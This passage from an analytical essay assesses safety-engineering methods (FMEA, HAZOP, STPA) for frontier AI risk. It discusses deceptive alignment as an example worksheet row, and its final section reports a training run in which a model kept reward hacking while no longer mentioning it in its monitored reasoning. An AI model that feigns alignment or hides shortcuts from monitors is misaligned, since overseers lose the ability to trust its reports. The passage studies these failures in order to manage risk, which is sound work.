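### An FMEA row for deceptive alignment

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, are more favourable to FMEA. They want AI developers to map the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely and how severe each path is. They list FMEA and its extension FMECA among the established tools developers could adapt for this. Their table of techniques also covers fault trees, event trees, bow ties and STPA, but not HAZOP.

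Their FMEA example is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to have the aims its developers want while pursuing others. The FMECA example adds the scores, which are in words:

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The alignment mechanism, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers |
| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment |
| Cause | Training rewards answers that trick the human reviewers |
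| Effect | The system takes harmful actions that nobody asked for, causing economic or physical damage |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but not zero |
| Detection | Extremely low |

The row connects a distant harm to a particular point in training where a developer could act, for example by giving reviewers more time or better tools to check answers. The detection column is also useful because the team has to work out how it would know if the failure had already happened.

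AI safety researchers were discussing deceptive alignment long before anyone put it in a worksheet, so the example shows how to record a known concern, not how to find a new one. The row also assumes that the cause leads to the effect. A model that learns to trick reviewers might only learn to make wrong answers look convincing, without having any goals of its own. Whether training turns that behavior into such goals is a hard question that can't be settled by filling in a worksheet.

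The row's "component" is also doubtful. Touzet and colleagues themselves write that today's advanced models are not assembled from parts that people designed and can interpret individually. Training on human ratings is a step in making the model, so the row would fit better in a process FMEA like the one from Schmitt and colleagues.

Touzet and colleagues say that the scores for deceptive alignment produce an "extreme criticality score", which justifies significant investment in further work. But the carmakers' risk priority number would not be extreme. Severity would be 10, and so would detection, because the failure is so hard to detect. If "low but not zero" means an occurrence score of 1, the product is 100 out of 1,000, the same as for the leaking valve stem in the reactor example. Deceptive alignment deserves attention because of its severity, and multiplying the scores hides this.

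Touzet and colleagues probably meant the row only as an illustration. When they list the paper's original contributions, they mention adapting fault trees, event trees and STPA, but not FMEA.

### What practitioners thought of FMEA

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners who might have to use FMEA for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. The interviews took place between June and August 2022 and covered six companies. All the practitioners worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, mostly as researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA, with a car tyre as the example, and ten minutes discussing it, and did the same for STPA.

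The interviewees liked FMEA's structure. Their existing methods varied from project to project, and they strongly agreed that ordered steps would help. One researcher said that defining failure modes explicitly was useful for machine learning and had not been "terribly well formalized until now". Many already knew something similar to FMEA, but parts of STPA were unfamiliar. The interviewees were good at naming failures, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers about poorer postcodes.

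Interviewees had more trouble with the first step of FMEA, listing what each part does. One researcher pointed out that a large model's functions are spread through it without clear boundaries. Interviewees suggested listing the uses of a product or the steps of its development instead. They also noticed that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, and wanted it to record who suffers each effect. They doubted they could find every failure.

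Some of the obstacles were organizational. Product teams earn credit for launches, which risk assessment can delay. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use FMEA or STPA.

The interviewees also questioned how either method would work on a system with many uses or no defined use, such as a large language model. Rismani and colleagues agree that this needs more investigation. They can't answer the question from their study, because they collected first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and nobody carried out a full FMEA.

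Rismani and colleagues reverse the detection score in their list of FMEA steps. They give failures a higher score the more likely someone is to detect them, but treat a higher total as a higher risk, so easily detected failures move up the list. On that scale, the row for deceptive alignment would score 10 instead of 100.

### The Oxford review

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a more recent review led from the University of Oxford, describes HAZOP and FMEA as classical ways to identify sources of risk. It doesn't recommend or reject either, because its purpose is to list unsolved problems. Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier AI "can strain" such methods, which engineers developed for bounded systems that behave predictably. One open problem they list is how to identify risks that arise from complex interactions or that nobody knows about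 yet.

One paper co-written by Papadatos and Murray classes FMEA as backward-chaining, together with the fishbone method, while another, which they co-wrote with Touzet and colleagues, calls it forward-chaining. Each row of an FMEA worksheet gives both a cause and an effect, so each label describes half of the row. Unlike the fishbone method, FMEA doesn't require the team to know the final harm in advance, so grouping the two makes their overlap look larger than it is.

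Ziosi and colleagues also note that many controls for frontier AI are new, and that some have no sustained record in real use. This is a problem for the control and detection columns of an FMEA, because AI companies often have no figures for how often their safeguards fail, such as a chemical plant engineer could look up for a type of alarm.

### What companies and the EU Code use

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, mentions neither HAZOP nor FMEA. Anthropic works from threat models, which describe specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and then tests what its models can do and how they behave. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must explain in each one how it decided which threat models to assess. The policy doesn't prescribe a technique for finding new threat models, and a HAZOP could help with that. Anthropic has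 borrowed from safety engineering before, when it drew on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) for the policy's October 2024 revision.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists what the company's risk assessments draw on, including model evaluations, outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. Neither HAZOP nor FMEA is on the list, but OpenAI also says it conducts "systemic risk modelling", a term broad enough to include FMEA. OpenAI (2026) says the foundation of its approach is still its older *Preparedness Framework*, which is organised around tracked categories of dangerous capability.

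Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "systematic risk identification", the stage at which chemical companies use HAZOP.

This focus on capabilities is common. METR, an independent evaluator, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and puts capability thresholds first among the elements they share. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is only one input to an estimate of risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that many companies pay less systematic attention to how people deploy a model, including who has access and which other systems it connects to. A HAZOP of an agent's tool calls would examine some of those connections.

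*From nuclear safety to LLM security* lists FMECA among methods that are uncommon or new in AI, and suggests that it might become useful as the stakes rise. It also reports a trial of its catalogue of more than 100 strategies on a language-model system that sometimes made things up. Reviewers judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. That is a reason to look at unfamiliar methods, though the result doesn't show whether FMECA was among the promising ones.

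According to Touzet and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to systemic risk modelling. METR (2025) quotes a further commitment to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the Code defines as going "beyond best practice". Neither commitment requires HAZOP or FMEA. A company could still use FMEA in its modelling, but it would be hard to argue that FMEA, a worksheet method from the 1940s, meets that standard on its own.

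## Whether bottom-up methods can work for general-purpose AI

The companies' frameworks don't explain why HAZOP and FMEA are missing from them. Perhaps nobody considered the methods, but there is also an argument that they can't work on a general-purpose model. It has five premises:

1. The methods need parts with known functions, and nobody specified what the parts of a trained network do.
2. They need a list made in advance, and a general-purpose system has no closed list of uses.
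3. They look for failures, but a system can do harm while working as built.
4. They take failures one at a time and miss interactions.
5. They assume that a failure stays as easy to detect after someone adds a control.

The premises don't bear equally on the two methods, since only FMEA is purely bottom-up.

### Parts without known functions

Training sets billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody decides in advance what any of them is for. This helps explain why Qi and colleagues' HAZOP of a network's layers produced weak results, and a design FMEA would have the same problem.

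The best reply is to analyse something that does have known functions, such as the process that makes the model (as in the ML FMEA) or the product around it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried this on text-to-image models. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They then separately analysed the preparation of training data, the finished product, and its use by artists.

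For data preparation, they took six filtering steps from the public documentation of the Parti model. A filter can remove too little, remove too much, fail completely or do something unintended. They checked each step for these problems and identified 22 failure modes, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. One that was new, as far as they knew, was that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words. Marginalised groups often coin such words, so the model could work poorly for artists from those groups.

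Finding this fault did not require looking inside the network, but the fault was in a filter, which has a stated function. Other faults arise in the network itself. For example, training might reward a model for agreeing with users. A process FMEA can list that reward as a cause of bad advice, but only tests on the finished model can show whether it learned to flatter people.

A HAZOP of the deployed system avoids the question by treating the whole model as one part that might output anything. The refund agent's payment tool accepts little more than a customer and an amount, so a team can work through the possible wrong calls without knowing why the agent would make them. This approach works less well when the output is free text that a person acts on, because advice can be wrong in far more ways than a payment.

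Because the network lacks known parts, analysts cannot do a design FMEA of it or a HAZOP of its layers. This lack has little effect on a process FMEA or on a HAZOP of the model's connections to other software.

### No closed list of uses

*ARGOS* objects to fixed lists of robot functions, and the objection applies even more to a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list everything people will ask it to do. This is a bigger problem for FMEA than for HAZOP, because every failure mode in FMEA is the failure of a listed function. HAZOP's guide words prompt the team to look for failures nobody foresaw, so the team doesn't need a list of failures.

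A HAZOP team still needs a design intent for each node. If the intent is "answer the user's question", the guide word "other than" covers almost everything a model could write, so the team has no specific deviation to discuss. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) had this problem with a text-to-image product. They found "use of the demo" too vague a scope to tell which hazards anyone could control, so they narrowed it to making and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard for a video. Narrowing the scope is sensible, but someone then has to repeat the analysis for every other use.

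Language models could make the repetition cheap. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, with the same plant drawing and prompt. The worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's, and the cheapest model produced one for 1.1 cents. But only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid, so similarity to an expert's worksheet is evidently a poor measure of whether the contents are right. Gemini listed the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, and at those rates an engineer would keep between 7 and 13 of them. The suggested safeguards were also mostly procedures.

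Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analysis and risk assessment, a related method that carmakers use. The cases came from real projects and all concerned a car that drives its wheels when it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, and the models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best score for tracing how the hazardous event comes about was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1.

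The models were also poor at rating the risks, with a best score of 0.261, where 1 is perfect. When asked to write out their reasoning first, they rated 41.0 per cent of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none, up from 14.9 per cent without that request.

Developers have since replaced the models used in both tests, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do. Neither test required the models to identify hazards of an AI system. Still, the results suggest having models propose rows and people score them, since an engineer can delete a wrong row in a minute but may not notice a missing one until an accident.

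The order in which engineers and the AI do the analysis may also matter. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from an AI's draft spend most of their time checking it and too little looking for what it left out. The paper estimates that checking takes 60 to 70 per cent of their effort, but does not measure it. One way to avoid this is for engineers to do their own analysis first and then ask the model what they missed.

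Drafts that take little effort to produce let a team cover more uses, but they don't make the list of uses complete. This objection applies to both methods, and more strongly to FMEA.

### Harm from a system that works

A model that writes effective malware on request has understood the request and written working code, as it was trained to do. A worksheet that defines the model's function as "write the code the user asks for" would therefore not list this as a failure.

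A team can fix that by including refusal in the function. Rismani and colleagues did this for the text-to-image product. They divided it into a prompt filter, the image model and a filter for finished pictures. The prompt filter's function was to screen out requests for adult content, so "no adult text prompt is filtered" became an ordinary failure mode.

The same step works in a HAZOP. Suppose a model is intended to help with every request except those that would help someone do serious harm. "More" refusal than intended means it turns away harmless questions. "Part of" suggests a model that refuses to give a complete harmful plan but supplies each step when the user asks for them separately. "As well as" suggests one that explains its refusal in enough detail to help the user anyway.

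Writing the intent is difficult. A security engineer testing an employer's network and a criminal attacking it may send exactly the same request, so a rule based on wording can't tell them apart. The team would have to account for who is asking and what access that person has. An intent can also overlook some groups of people. Rismani and colleagues point out that a filter based on one group's social norms could work well for that group and badly for another. A team that writes the intent as "screen out adult content" would miss this problem unless someone asked whose idea of adult content the filter uses.

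Misuse also makes FMEA's occurrence score less reliable. The rate at which a valve sticks doesn't depend on anyone's intent, but an attacker who finds a way past a filter will use it again and may publish it, so a score of 1 can quickly become a 10. This affects HAZOP less because the team rarely estimates a probability. Otherwise the objection applies equally to both methods, since each looks for departures from an intent that somebody has to write down.

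### Failures that interact

An FMEA worksheet leaves out combinations of failures. Adding them all would be impractical, since 100 failure modes have 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. A HAZOP team does somewhat better because it can trace a deviation at one node to a cause at another, but it also examines one deviation at a time.

*ARGOS* gives an example of a hazard that an FMEA can miss. A robot is carrying hot soup when a child runs in front of it. The robot makes an emergency stop, as designed, and the soup spills on the child. An FMEA might list "robot hits child" with the emergency stop as the control, but omit the risk that stopping spills the soup. The ARGOS software uses a language model to combine up to three such factors, and it expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazardous ones.

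Groups of AI agents create more interactions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. It considers the easier case, in which one organisation controls all the agents, and describes six failure modes. The last column below gives this report's judgement of how well HAZOP and FMEA would handle each one.

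| Failure mode | What happens | Would examining one part or link at a time find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's error passes to others, which build on it | Often, if the team follows the effects far enough |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misread messages, lose information or talk in loops | Yes, especially in a HAZOP that treats messages as the flow |
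| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | No, because each row assumes that the other agents work |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them | Unlikely, because the worksheet counts the second agent as a safeguard |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants | Sometimes, if the team examines the handover between them |
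| Mixed motive dynamics | Each agent pursues its own goal sensibly, with a bad result overall | No, because no agent departs from its intent |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias are the most awkward of the six, because both make a worksheet look safer than the system is.

### Whether STPA does better

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Koessler and Schuett suggest as a possible alternative, deals with interactions directly. An analyst looks for instructions that would be unsafe in the circumstances, whether or not any part has failed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe four steps, shown here with the refund agent:

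1. Name the losses that matter, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of what the team can control. The shop could lose money, and the hazard is a refund that it doesn't owe.
2. Draw who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. The manager sets rules for the agent, the agent instructs the payment tool, and the tool reports its payments.
3. Go through each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too briefly. It is unsafe for the agent to order a refund while an earlier one is still pending.
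4. Work out how that could come about. Perhaps the tool reports payments only once a day, so the agent takes a pending refund for a failed one and orders another.

In this invented case, the tool reported on schedule and the agent followed its rule for missing payments. A HAZOP team could also find the double refund using the guide word "more". STPA's advantage is that its diagram includes the tool's reports back to the agent, so the team has to ask whether they arrive in time.

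Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to the text-to-image product, a rare direct comparison. For data preparation, FMEA identified 22 failure modes and STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions. For the finished product, the totals were 14 and 16. Both methods uncovered the filter that deletes new English words. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use.

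That difference may come more from what the researchers included in each analysis than from the method. Their STPA diagram included the two teams, while their FMEA covered six filtering steps and no people. A process FMEA with the step "send the requirements" would have a row for sending them late. STPA does make it harder to leave the teams out, since someone has to set the filters.

The same researcher also led both analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so ideas from one could easily carry over to the other. Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and the counts don't show which method would find more if a separate team applied each one.

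STPA only partly avoids the problem of parts without known functions. Its first three steps need only a diagram of who controls what. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew their boundaries around development and use because developers control the data and the design but not what a model learns. But in the fourth step, the analyst asks whether the controller has a wrong picture of the situation or a faulty way of deciding. If the controller is a trained network, nobody specified its way of deciding, so the analyst again has to guess.

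The open list of uses is a problem for STPA too. The analysis that narrowed "use of the demo" to a storyboard was an STPA. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also had to add a type of cause that traditional STPA doesn't normally consider, in which a system's abilities or uses grow faster than its safeguards.

Software can enforce completeness only within the STPA diagram. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) creates a slot for every combination of controller, instruction and type of unsafe action, and a language model must fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model also proposes the diagram, and if it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no slots for that controller. Open-ended use is therefore a problem for STPA as well as for bottom-up methods, so replacing FMEA with STPA won't solve it.

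### Controls that make failures harder to detect

Training can, in effect, teach a model to hide its faults, a problem that adding a control to a chemical plant doesn't usually create. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a case involving reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. In one small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning.

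According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without the mistake, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. If the signs in the solutions rose in proportion to the true number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

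Suppose an FMEA team had scored this failure 6 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 2 for detection, giving an RPN of 60. After the penalty, the team sees far less talk of shortcuts, so it lowers occurrence to 2 and records an RPN of 24. But occurrence is actually 6 and detection is 5, so the RPN should be 180. These scores are invented, but the Google run would have encouraged an error in the same direction.

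FMEA already requires the team to score the row again after each change. This helps only if the team rescores detection as well as occurrence and uses evidence that doesn't come from the monitor. Google could see the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. The team would also need to revisit every other row that relies on the same monitor, including rows about failures unrelated to the penalty.

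Asking about side effects before making the change is better still. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* mentions a framework for deciding when developers can train on written reasoning without making it much less readable. It also recommends preparing to lose this kind of monitoring altogether. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

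This objection applies mainly to FMEA, because HAZOP has no detection score, though a HAZOP worksheet's list of existing safeguards can go out of date in the same way. But a HAZOP of the training process might have caught the mistake. If the node is the penalty and the intent is to apply it to the model's answers, the guide word "as well as" quickly leads to the possibility that the penalty also affects the reasoning. This is much easier to see in hindsight.
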